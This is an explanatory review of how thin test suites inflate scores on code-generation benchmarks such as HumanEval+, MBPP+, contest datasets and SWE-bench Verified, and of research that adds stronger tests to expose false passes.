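| HumanEval's own | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Added for coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Added for mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Added for other models' wrong programs | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| Added for all three goals | about 16 | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| All of HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

Under the full test set, GPT-4 no longer passed 20 tasks. It failed only four of these when the added tests were chosen for code coverage, nine when they were chosen to detect planted faults, and 16 when they were tests that had caught other models. The coverage result is expected, since coverage can't reveal a missing check. Choosing tests by planted faults caught more failures with almost no increase in their number, but still missed more than half of the 20.

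Wrong programs written by models were the best guide for choosing tests, which suggests that different models often fail on the same inputs. Benchmark builders can therefore collect wrong programs from old models and use them to choose tests for new ones. However, GPT-4 and ChatGPT are closely related, so tests chosen from ChatGPT's mistakes may work better on GPT-4 than on a model from another developer or one from several years later. For StarCoder, an open model from a different group, the tests chosen from other models' mistakes caught all eight tasks that the full set caught, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4 alone.

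In the small set, which Liu and colleagues released as HumanEval+ Mini, about six well-chosen inputs per task exposed most of the errors found by the 750 behind the 80-fold increase. But to find those six, Liu and colleagues first had to generate the 750 and run many wrong programs on them.

### The same treatment for MBPP

The EvalPlus project later extended MBPP into MBPP+, which has 35 times as many tests. It started with 427 tasks that MBPP's creators had already cleaned up. According to the notes on the EvalPlus leaderboard, the project checked each task by hand and kept the 399 that were well formed.

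In an early EvalPlus results file, GPT-4 Turbo scored 83.5% on MBPP's original tests and 70.7% on the extended ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 82.5% to 69.7%, WizardCoder from 73.2% to 59.9%, and Google's Gemini Pro from 72.9% to 57.9%. The four models ranked in the same order on both sets of tests. Their drops of 13 to 15 points are somewhat larger than GPT-4's on HumanEval, which is consistent with MBPP's thinner tests.

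Broken tasks in the benchmark caused some of that fall. In April 2024 the project removed another 21 of them and told users to expect pass@1 to rise by about four points. GPT-4 Turbo's scores equal 333 and 282 tasks out of 399. If it had failed all 21 broken tasks under the extended tests, its score on the remaining 378 would be 74.6%, which matches the predicted rise. Its score on the original tests would then be 82.5% if it had passed all the broken tasks there and 88.1% if it had passed none, so the gap on the cleaned benchmark could be about 8 to 13.5 points. The original tests inflated the score in either case, but the first published gap may have been too high by half or more.

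### Has the gap closed?

Recent models score close to the maximum on HumanEval's original tests. In *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and scores that OpenAI updated until July 2025, GPT-4.1 scores 94.5% and o4-mini 97.3%, or 99.3% at its highest reasoning setting. These scores no longer track general ability very well, since the larger o3 model, also at its high setting, scores 88.4%, the same as GPT-4 in 2023, though it beats o4-mini on a test of graduate-level science questions. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) tested six models on the 164 tasks and reports that Claude Sonnet 4 failed only two. All six models solved 113 tasks and none solved one task, so only the other 50 could distinguish any of the models.

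*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) measured four current models on HumanEval+ with one attempt per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96.4%, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B 96.1%, a smaller Gemma 4 model 89.2%, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 81.3%. Kadam doesn't report scores on the original tests, but HumanEval+ includes those tests, so a model can't score lower on the original set than on the extended one. The gap between the two scores is therefore at most 3.6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.9 for Gemma 4 31B, less than a third of GPT-4's 12.2-point gap. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap could be as large as 18.7 points, so these results don't show whether it is smaller than GPT-4's.

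The shrinkage may be due to better programming or to contamination, which means that a model's training data contained the benchmark's tasks or their solutions. HumanEval has been public since 2021 and HumanEval+ since 2023, and EvalPlus warns on its leaderboard that contamination can affect models whose developers don't publish their training data. Contamination would raise both of a model's scores, but by different amounts depending on what its training data included. A model that had memorised only HumanEval's original solutions would score 100% on the original tests and about 87% on the extended ones, where 21 of those solutions fail. The two leading models score well above 87% on the extended tests, so memorising the original solutions can't explain their results. They may have learned to write better code or been trained on corrected solutions, and the scores alone aren't enough to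 tell which.

Kadam classes HumanEval+ as likely contaminated and also tested the models on programming contests held after all four had finished training. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 69.8% of those problems and Gemma 4 31B solved 27.7%, although the two are practically tied on HumanEval+. Contest problems are much harder than HumanEval's, so the gap doesn't directly measure contamination, but it does show that a tie on HumanEval+ is very weak evidence that two models are equally good.

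Techniques that should improve a model's code can lower its HumanEval+ score. When Gemma 4 31B planned its program before writing it, and software picked the best of four attempts, its score dropped from 96.1% to 85.6%. On the new contests, its score rose from 27.7% to 30.6% with the same technique, a change within the margin of error. Most of the other techniques also lowered the HumanEval+ scores of the two leading models, and none had a clear effect on the contest scores. Kadam suggests that contamination may have made the HumanEval+ score without these techniques unusually high, or that a model near the maximum has more room to fall than to rise. Both explanations fit the data. Either way, the last few points on HumanEval+ are unstable, so a difference there is not good evidence about edge cases.

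The few remaining errors seem to be ordinary ones. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 24 tasks spread evenly across HumanEval, with about 203 inputs per task. Between 3% and 12% of first attempts had bugs, all of them mistakes in basic logic. In task 107, for example, a loop stopped one number too early, which almost any test would reveal. The paper attributes this to HumanEval's unusually clear descriptions, which include worked examples and assume that inputs are valid. That seems plausible, and it limits what one can conclude from the small gap. Models have become good at the edge cases of 164 well-described and very public functions, but requests from working programmers are rarely as clear.

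### Thin tests in a newer benchmark

Not all benchmark builders have learned from HumanEval+. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) audited the tests of two benchmarks for code editing, in which a model receives existing code and an instruction to change it. The older, CanItEdit, has 105 problems invented by experienced programmers, with a median of 13 tests each. Its builders checked that the code for each problem fails the test suite before the edit and passes it afterwards. The newer, EDIT-Bench, has 108 problems taken from the real requests of programmers using an editor extension. Its problems have a median of four tests, fewer than HumanEval had in 2021, and 14 of them have only one.

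Coverage is also low in EDIT-Bench, where the tests for a typical problem execute 40% of the file, compared with 100% in CanItEdit. For the lines that the edit changed, the median is 86%, but in 11 problems the tests execute none of those lines. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined 39 problems where the tests execute less than three quarters of the changed lines. In 35 of them, coverage was low because of a deliberate choice, such as a test that inspects the program's text without running it. They judged only the other four test suites to be plainly inadequate. The coverage measurements are slightly circular because EDIT-Bench has no published reference solutions, so the researchers had to use model-written programs that had already passed the tests.

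Unlike a newly written function, an edit can also break code that already worked. Of the test suites with low coverage, 59% would not detect a change outside the part that the instruction mentions. In one problem, the model must add dropout layers, a standard component, to a neural network. The tests count these layers, so a program that adds them but also changes the size of the network's filters still passes. Adding more inputs, as EvalPlus does, would not necessarily help, because someone must first decide to check the rest of the program.

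Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur did not write stronger tests and rerun the models, so the number of false passes in EDIT-Bench is unknown. They did find false failures. All 40 models had failed the same 15 problems, and in 11 of these the benchmark was at fault. To pass one test, a program must accept 5 as the sum of the squares of 1, 1, 1 and 2, which is 7. Seven models correctly rejected it and were marked wrong. EDIT-Bench scores may therefore be too high on some problems and too low on others, and adding more inputs would correct only some of these errors.

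## Programming-contest problems judged with stronger tests

Stronger tests are easier to add to programming-contest problems than to EDIT-Bench, because contests have thousands of correct solutions and EDIT-Bench has no reference solutions. An entrant writes a complete program that reads text and prints an answer, and a website called an online judge runs it on a large set of hidden tests. The problem statement gives exact input limits, such as a list of 1 to 100,000 whole numbers, so it is almost always clear whether an edge case is valid. It also limits running time and memory, and a program that gives the right answers too slowly counts as wrong. Online judges have already marked millions of programs right or wrong, so researchers can check how often a new test suite agrees with the official one.

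The official tests also miss some wrong programs. Kaibo Liu and others (not the EvalPlus team) ran random extra tests on 541,552 accepted programs from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, and found wrong ones in 43.1% of 939 problems, as cited in *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025).

Competitors on Codeforces, one of the largest contest sites, also look for such programs. During a contest, they can study a rival's accepted program and submit an input meant to break it, called a hack. Competitors gain points for a successful hack and lose points for a failed one. Hort and Moonen collected the records of about a million attempts. Roughly two in five succeeded (42.1% according to their chart, but 39.2% when calculated from their counts), and another 15.4% broke the problem's input rules. About three quarters of the successful hacks produced a wrong answer, and about a fifth made the program exceed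 its time limit.

The published dataset has 288,617 hacks for 5,578 problems. Codeforces abbreviates long inputs in its records, so Hort and Moonen had to leave out 104,765 successful hacks, more than a quarter of the total. The dataset therefore under-represents faults that only large inputs expose.

### AlphaCode's check by hand

DeepMind's researchers had met the same obstacle when they built AlphaCode, an early model for contest problems. Their dataset, CodeContests, included problems from Codeforces and other sources, but Codeforces doesn't show tests longer than about 400 characters in full. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) checked how much this mattered by examining one passing program for each of 50 problems that a small version of the model had solved. They did the same for HumanEval and for APPS, an older collection of 10,000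 problems.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

DeepMind's AlphaCode team made the added tests by altering existing inputs, much as EvalPlus did a year later, and kept a new input if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. The team also dropped evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer, such as YES, because a program that always printed that answer could pass. Together, the two steps cut the share of accepted programs that were actually wrong from 62% to 4%.

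These figures are rough because each dataset's sample had only 50 programs. The 4% is two programs, and the true rate could easily be 10%. The high rates are also partly due to the number of attempts per problem, which was 200 on HumanEval, 10,000 on APPS and a million on CodeContests. False passes accumulate over that many attempts, so the 30% for HumanEval doesn't measure the error in an ordinary one-attempt score.

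The added tests did much less to catch slow programs. Subtracting one column from the other shows that 42% of the programs checked at the end gave right answers but were too slow, compared with 26% at the start. This is to be expected from tests made by slightly changing short inputs.

### Invalid tests

An input can be invalid even when 30 correct programs agree on the output. For example, a problem might ask for an order in which to do a set of tasks and promise that no task depends on itself, even indirectly. Changing one number in a valid input can create a circular dependency, which leaves no right answer. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests against the problems' stated limits and found that only 67.1% were valid.

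For the replacement dataset, one language-model agent writes a program that generates inputs for a problem, and another writes a program that verifies that they follow the problem's rules. Invalid inputs go back to the first agent with the reason they failed. When a problem has several right answers, a third program, called a checker, judges the output. The dataset covers 11,690 problems, and its versions average from 25 to 98 tests per problem.

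Wang and colleagues then ran both test suites on 1.72 million programs that people had submitted to contests, all with known verdicts. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs, which the researchers attribute to invalid inputs and the lack of checkers. They also counted the problems on which a suite accepted at least 90% of the correct programs and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones. The new dataset had nearly twice as many such problems as the old one when the number of tests was similar, and over 80% more when it had a quarter as many tests.

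### Tests built to be hard

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on test difficulty. Its dataset, HardTests, contains 26,600 problems from 13 contest sites. For each problem, GPT-4o writes ten short inputs directly, then writes programs that generate random inputs of up to full size. If the answer falls into categories such as yes and no, it writes a generator for each category instead. Finally, it proposes several flawed solutions and writes generators for inputs that would make them fail. Up to eight accepted human programs provide the correct outputs. Using the model costs about 23 cents per problem.

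One example shows why random inputs aren't enough. Given a row of up to 100,000 squares, each with a height, the task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill. A model's program walked right from every square until the path rose. With random heights, nearly every walk ends after a step or two, so the program is fast and passes. If the heights of 100,000 squares fall steadily from left to right, every walk continues to the end of the row, and the program takes about 5 billion steps and runs out of time.

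Treating official verdicts as correct, He and colleagues compared HardTests with CodeContests and with TACO, a larger dataset in which a language model wrote the test inputs directly. Of the GPT-4o programs that passed HardTests, 7% were actually wrong, compared with 12% for TACO and 15% for CodeContests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 21%, 39% and 48%. HardTests rejected 4% of GPT-4o's correct programs, while TACO rejected 25% and CodeContests rejected 11%.

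The small model's figures are worse partly because it wrote fewer correct programs. If a share p of all programs are correct, and a suite passes a share a of the wrong ones and b of the correct ones, then

share of passing programs that are wrong = (1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + pb)

With the same tests, the share of passing programs that are wrong rises when fewer programs are correct to begin with. For example, if a test suite passes 15% of wrong programs and 96% of correct ones, about 13% of the passing programs are wrong when half of all programs are correct, and 75% are wrong when only 5% are correct. On the hardest problems, 44% of the small model's passing programs were wrong under HardTests and 82% under TACO.

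On programs written by people, however, HardTests did slightly worse than TACO. Of the programs that passed HardTests, 21% were wrong, compared with 19% for TACO. He et al. attribute this to program speed. HardTests adds large inputs, which expose slow programs, and 30.0% of the models' wrong programs failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human programs. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that a suite's rank depends on who wrote the programs being tested.

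### Automated hacking in 2026

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, built an agent that imitates human hackers. It takes a wrong program that the existing tests accept, runs it on small inputs to find its weakness, and writes an input to break it. A verified solution supplies the correct output. They added the inputs that succeeded to CodeContests+ and compared the result, CodeContests++, with four earlier suites on 2,000 problems. The table gives the share of wrong programs that each suite accepted and the share of correct programs that it rejected.

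| Suite | Wrong accepted, one right answer | Correct rejected, one right answer | Wrong accepted, several right answers | Correct rejected, several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7% | 1.0% | 22.3% | 15.3% |
| HardTests | 20.8% | 1.7% | 24.6% | 13.4% |
| TACO | 16.3% | 3.5% | 14.5% | 17.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3% | 4.0% | 16.0% | 3.4% |
| CodeContests++ | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 3.6% |

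The comparison favors the older suites, because Shi, Yin and colleagues first removed every invalid test and gave all five suites improved checkers. That is probably why CodeContests rejects only 1% of correct programs on problems with one right answer. The results in the bottom row are probably also inflated, because the agent aimed its hacks at wrong programs from the same collection. The suite would presumably catch fewer new wrong programs.

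Model scores changed much less than on HumanEval+. Under the stricter tests, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B, without its step-by-step reasoning, fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. Shi, Yin and colleagues point out that GPT-5-Mini overtook Gemini-3.0-Flash, but the two were only 0.2 points apart both before and after, which is too small a gap to show that either model is better.

### How few tests could catch the known faults

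Another way to judge tests is to collect wrong programs and count how many the tests catch. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* with TestCase-Eval, which has 500 Codeforces problems from 2024 and 200 wrong human-written programs for each. In one task, a model is given only the problem and writes up to 20 inputs. Qwen3-32B's inputs caught 95.7% of the wrong programs, close to the 97.2% that two expert competitors caught on a sample of 20 problems. In the other task, the model is given one wrong program and must make it fail with a single input. The experts succeeded 93.3% of the time, and Qwen3-32B, the best of 19 models, succeeded 43.8% of the time.

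A set of inputs can catch nearly all wrong programs even when its author is poor at finding a particular fault, because most wrong programs fail on many inputs. TestCase-Eval contains no correct programs, so it can't measure how often tests wrongly reject them.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, asked how many different faults such a collection really contains. They record the results as a table, or matrix, with a row for each wrong program and a column for each official test. A 1 means that the program fails the test and a 0 that it passes. This is their example, with the programs renamed:

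| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Programs B and C fail the same tests, so their faults look the same in the table. The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so a program's results on those two tests determine its result on test 3. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of columns in which none can be calculated by adding or subtracting multiples of the others. Here the rank is three, and the columns for tests 1, 2 and 4 form such a set.

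The results of a set of independent tests as large as the rank determine the results of all the other tests. The set therefore catches every wrong program that the full suite catches, and distinguishes any two programs that the full suite distinguishes. The rank is only an upper limit on the number of tests needed to catch every wrong program. Tests 3 and 4 alone catch all four programs, though A and B get the same results on both.

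Luo and colleagues used this to build TC-Bench, which has 877 problems. For each problem, they kept as many wrong programs as the rank, choosing programs whose failures overlap as little as possible. That left 9,347 programs, or about 11 per problem. In principle, about 11 well-chosen official tests would catch every wrong program in an average problem's table. As with the small version of HumanEval+, these tests can be chosen only after running everything, and they may miss mistakes that nobody has made yet.

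TC-Bench excludes programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, because almost any suite catches those. On a sample of 100 problems, one method of generating tests with Claude 4 caught nearly all the wrong programs in the unfiltered collection but just over half of those in TC-Bench. No combination of model and method caught more than 63% on the full benchmark. The unfiltered figure is better for estimating how much a benchmark score is inflated, because common mistakes should count for more than rare ones, while TC-Bench is better for finding which kinds of mistakes a suite misses.

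### Small inputs, large inputs and slow programs

None of these studies reports how many false passes came from minimum-size or degenerate inputs. Contest rules exclude many of the degenerate inputs that break ordinary functions. The walking problem guarantees at least one square, so an empty row is invalid, and contest programs read plain text, so they never receive a null value. The remaining cases are single-element lists, zeros where the limits allow them, and equal values. HardTests includes some of these. For a problem about turning one number into another by repeated multiplication, one of its generators makes the two numbers equal, so the right answer is zero steps.

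The judges' verdicts separate slow programs from wrong answers, but large inputs can also cause wrong answers. TC-Bench keeps only programs with a wrong-answer verdict, and Luo and colleagues describe one of its problems in detail. Given up to a million numbers and a group size, a program must report the smallest and largest number in every group of that many consecutive numbers. They reduced 96 wrong programs to eight. Four of the eight allocate too little memory for the largest inputs, for example an array with 510,000 places where the problem needs a million. Another mishandles the first number in the list, which is an edge case but not a degenerate input. Claude 4's 40 tests caught six of the eight. The two they missed both allocate too little memory, and exposing them takes close to a million numbers in a particular order.

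In HardTests, He and colleagues also tried parts of the suite separately, which gives some idea of how much the larger inputs matter. With only the short inputs, 58% of the passing programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were wrong. Adding the random and by-category inputs reduced this to 35%, and adding the inputs aimed at imagined flaws reduced it to 21%. For GPT-4o the figures were 19%, 9% and 7%. Each step added more tests as well as larger ones, so size may not explain all of the improvement, but a suite of short inputs clearly misses many wrong contest programs.

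Models are worse at writing tests that expose slow programs than tests that expose incorrect ones. On TestCase-Eval, Qwen3-32B's tests exposed 52% of the programs with a wrong-answer verdict and 21% of those that had exceeded the time limit. A likely reason is that a model can't easily write out an input of 100,000 numbers, which is why HardTests and CodeContests+ have it write a program that generates the input instead.

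### Better tests as training rewards

Developers also use contest tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes programs, receives a reward when one passes the tests, and becomes more likely to write programs like it. When the tests misjudge a program, the model is rewarded for a mistake or denied the reward for a correct solution.

He et al. trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the same 5,000 or so problems, one using TACO's tests and the other using their own. They tested both copies on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems.

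| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training with HardTests produced the better model, but its pass@1 score was less than one point above the untrained model's. At pass@10, the 7.6-point gap between the models trained with the two suites amounts to eight problems.

In a second experiment, the model was trained on its own programs without rewards. Training on programs that had passed HardTests gave a pass@1 of 36.0%, compared with 34.0% for programs that had failed and 32.8% for a random mixture. All three are below the model's original 38.5%, although training on the passing programs raised pass@10 to 60.0%. A mixture of right and wrong programs should hardly do worse than wrong ones alone, so differences of a point or so in these experiments are probably noise.

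Wang and colleagues compared CodeContests+ with the original tests in the same way, using a larger, 32-billion-parameter model. On LiveCodeBench, the new tests raised pass@1 from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. They averaged the scores over 15 answers per problem, which makes these small gains more believable than if they had used a single answer.

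In both comparisons, the suite that trained the better model was stricter, but it also rejected fewer correct programs. TACO rejected about a fifth to a quarter of the models' correct programs, and the original CodeContests rejected nearly all of them on thousands of problems. The gains may therefore come mostly from rewarding more correct programs rather than from strictness. Shi, Yin and colleagues come closer to isolating strictness, because adding hacks to CodeContests+ hardly changed how many correct programs it rejected. They report that Qwen3-4B did better on LiveCodeBench at every level of difficulty after training with the hacks than after training on standard data.

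*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) also starts from CodeContests+, but argues that its tests are too similar to one another to make good rewards. The paper's replacement, RobustTests, uses faulty programs to guide the choice of new tests. The paper reports fewer false passes and a model that does better on unfamiliar problems.

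## Retesting fixes to real software projects

Unlike contest problems, bug reports for real software rarely specify which inputs are valid. This makes extra tests for a fix harder to write, and a fix that fails one of them may still be correct.

The most widely used benchmark of such repairs is SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or request filed with the project) that a human developer has already resolved. The developer's fix was submitted as a pull request (a proposed change), and the project's maintainers accepted it. Epoch AI, a research group, considers the setup realistic. The model receives what a maintainer would see, the issue and the code before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of edits to the code). It usually works as a coding agent, with software that lets it search and edit the project's files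 and run commands. It can run the project's existing tests, but it doesn't see the ones that came with the human fix.

### How SWE-bench scores a repair

A pull request that fixes a bug normally adds or changes some tests. SWE-bench applies these test changes along with the model's patch, runs the tests and uses the results from two groups. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check that the patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

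Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. A patch can therefore break a feature tested in another file and still count as correct.

Most of the research on false passes uses SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI hired 93 developers to select the tasks, mainly to exclude ones with vague descriptions or with tests that reject correct patches. The developers were not looking for tests that accept wrong patches, which are harder to spot by reading.

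Tests from pull requests are prone to accepting wrong patches. A developer who has just fixed a bug needs a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The developer can read the new code, so they have little reason to test for mistakes it doesn't contain. Someone else who attempts the same fix may make those mistakes, and the tests won't catch them. OpenAI notes that these tests can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one specific change.

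The problem is older than language models. Early repair programs searched for any edit that made the failing tests pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu recount that in 2015, Martinez and others judged only 11 of 84 such repairs to be correct. Those programs could use the tests during the search, so they tended to find edits that passed whether or not they were correct. Agents on SWE-bench can't see the deciding tests, so a false pass there is more likely to be an ordinary mistake that the tests don't cover.

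### A password that is a number

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database system. The new code had to put the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program hands to another. In essence, the human fix was:

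```python
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

The top-ranked agent at the time left out the conversion to text:

```python
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The original tests used only text passwords, such as "secret", which both versions handle. If the password is the number 123456, the second version fails, because Python accepts only text in an environment variable. Twenty-five patches with this mistake had passed the original tests, and a coverage report would not have shown that numeric passwords were untested.

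The example is debatable because the issue asked for a reorganisation of the code and, at least as the paper summarises it, did not mention numeric passwords. A numeric password could be a valid setting or an invalid input that Django need not accept. However, the human fix converts numeric passwords, which suggests that its author expected them.

### How SWE-ABS finds what the tests miss

Yu, Cao and colleagues built SWE-ABS to add tests in two stages. It starts by giving GPT-5 the issue, the human fix and the original tests, and telling it to cover as many corner cases as possible. GPT-5 then reviews its own tests for details that only the human fix would satisfy. In a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, one test required an exact error message. The revised version required only a few key words and the names of the columns involved.

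The first stage then looks for untested code near the fix. An analysis program lists the lines in the same function or class that set a value the fix uses or use a value the fix sets. If the new tests don't execute all of these lines, GPT-5 writes more tests to reach the rest.

The second stage adapts mutation testing. GPT-5 writes up to two plausible but wrong fixes per task, each of which must pass the original tests. Three models then vote on whether each fix is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the human fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues classified 100 of these fixes by hand and agreed with the models on 98%. When a wrong fix passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to reject it. When a fix equivalent to the human one fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

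In another Astropy task, data files mark missing values with the word NO, which can be written in any mix of upper and lower case. One of the invented fixes accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed the original tests, which used only the first two spellings.

### One passing patch in five

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, and 2,184 of them (19.78%) failed the new tests. For 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), the new tests rejected at least one patch that had previously passed. The agent TRAE, using ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%. Agents lost 14.56 points on average.

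GPT-5's first batch of tests strengthened 190 tasks. Tests aimed at unexecuted lines added 8 more, and tests aimed at the invented wrong fixes added another 53, for a total of 251. Coverage had also been the weakest guide on HumanEval. The invented fixes led to tests that caught real agents' mistakes, which is some evidence that faults planted by a model resemble the faults that models make.

All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were within 8.4 points of each other and four had tied at 71.2%, so even small changes in score could reorder them. The same paper also retests 29 model configurations that all ran in one simple agent, with original scores from 8.0% to 74.4%. None of those moved more than three places. The thin tests therefore misranked the closely scored agents at the top of the leaderboard but kept the broad order of the models intact.

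SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark with tasks in four programming languages, and the best agent scored 45.89% on it. The new tests strengthened 97 of 150 tasks, or 64.7%, and lowered the average score by 16.46 points. Yu, Cao and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can be hard for models and still have weak tests. The 64.7% isn't quite comparable with the rate for Verified, because the 150 Pro tasks were all ones that at least one agent had solved. The 500 Verified tasks may include some that no agent solved, and those can't count as strengthened. TRAE alone solved 394, so the Verified rate among solved tasks is between 50.2% and 63.7%. The Pro figure also rests on patches from only 13 agents, which gave the new tests fewer chances to catch a mistake. The conclusion still seems right, since nothing here suggests that Pro's tests are stronger.

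### Are the new tests fair?

GPT-5 could see the human fix when it wrote the tests, so the tests might reject correct patches that differed from that fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 had tests tied to details of the human fix. One of these tasks concerns pytest, a testing tool that crashed when it displayed certain binary data. The human fix happens to limit the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required that limit, although the issue doesn't. The researchers revised or removed such tests before they calculated the results above.

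They describe 53 out of 500, or 10.6%, as a false-negative rate. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) object that this is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Nobody has measured the share of correct patches rejected. Leaving out the 53 tasks, instead of repairing their tests, reduces the rejected patches to 1,683 of 11,041, or 15.2%. Nearly a quarter of the rejections therefore depend on tests that had to be repaired by hand, so the lower figure is safer to quote.

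Some doubt remains about how many of the rejected patches were wrong. The researchers sorted 100 of them by type of error but had no category for patches rejected by mistake. They also rebuilt the tests for 50 tasks with a different model, GLM-4.7. Its tests strengthened 31 tasks, as many as GPT-5's, but lowered the average score by 15.9 points instead of 19.4. The number of patches that fail therefore depends partly on which model wrote the tests.

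Model-written tests often do badly when they must both accept correct patches and reject wrong ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures this on 619 tasks, with patches from many agents. Wu and colleagues report that the best setup distinguished the old code from the human fix on 59% of tasks but judged every sampled patch correctly on only 9%. The second standard is strict, because each task has about 130 patches and a single misjudgement fails the task. It also treats the official tests as correct, so a model-written test counts as mistaken if it rejects a wrong patch that the official tests passed. In SWE-ABS, the model saw the human fix and people checked every task, which is help that most model-written tests don't have.

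### Two earlier estimates

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found insufficient tests in far fewer tasks, 26 of the 500 in Verified. The researchers' tool gave GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and the project's code, and the model chose where to add a new test and wrote it. If an agent's patch and the human fix gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were at fault.

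When Yu, Cao and colleagues reran UTBoost's tests on the newer patches, only 10 of the 500 tasks counted as strengthened, and 105 of the 11,041 patches failed. A task counts as strengthened only if a new test catches a mistake made by some agent, and the newer agents may no longer make some of the older mistakes.

UTBoost also exposed false passes caused by misread test results rather than missing inputs. SWE-bench uses a small program to read test results from a log, and this program misread tests whose entries ran over more than one line. Yu, Zhu and colleagues corrected it and found 79 patches in Verified that had counted as passing even though they failed tests already in the benchmark.

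Wang, Pradel and Liu studied 877 passing patches from three agents. When they ran all of each project's tests instead of only the changed test files, they found that 68 patches (7.8%) had broken something. One patch changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, which made the encoding incompatible with the existing decoding function. Such mistakes are easy to catch, since the tests already exist.

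The researchers then used their own tool, PatchDiff, which gives GPT-4o-mini both the agent's patch and the human fix and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. The tool runs each test 20 times on both versions and discards those with unstable results. It found that 260 patches, or 29.6%, behaved differently from the human fix.

A difference does not necessarily make a patch wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide on the other 51 because the issues did not specify the correct behavior. They then scaled up from the 22 and added the patches that only the projects' own tests had caught. This gave an estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that the agents' scores were about six points too high. Counting all 51 undecided patches as wrong would raise the 11% to about 31%.

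### Why the estimates differ so much

| A passing patch counts against the agent if it | Patches | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 1.0% | Yu, Cao and colleagues |
| fails any of the project's own tests | 877 | 7.8% | Wang, Pradel and Liu |
| is clearly wrong on inspection | 77, scaled up to 877 | 11% | Wang, Pradel and Liu |
| fails SWE-ABS's tests, leaving out 53 tasks | 11,041 | 15.2% | Yu, Cao and colleagues |
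| fails SWE-ABS's tests | 11,041 | 19.8% | Yu, Cao and colleagues |
| behaves differently from the human fix | 877 | 29.6% | Wang, Pradel and Liu |

Wu and colleagues decline to pool rates like these because each comes from its own set of patches and its own rule for calling a patch wrong. The rule probably matters most. In the PatchDiff study, Wang, Pradel and Liu left two thirds of the patches they inspected undecided. Their rate is 11% if those patches count as correct and 31% if they count as wrong. SWE-ABS has no undecided category and treats every patch that fails a new test as wrong. Its rate of 20% falls between the two PatchDiff figures. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what vague issues require.

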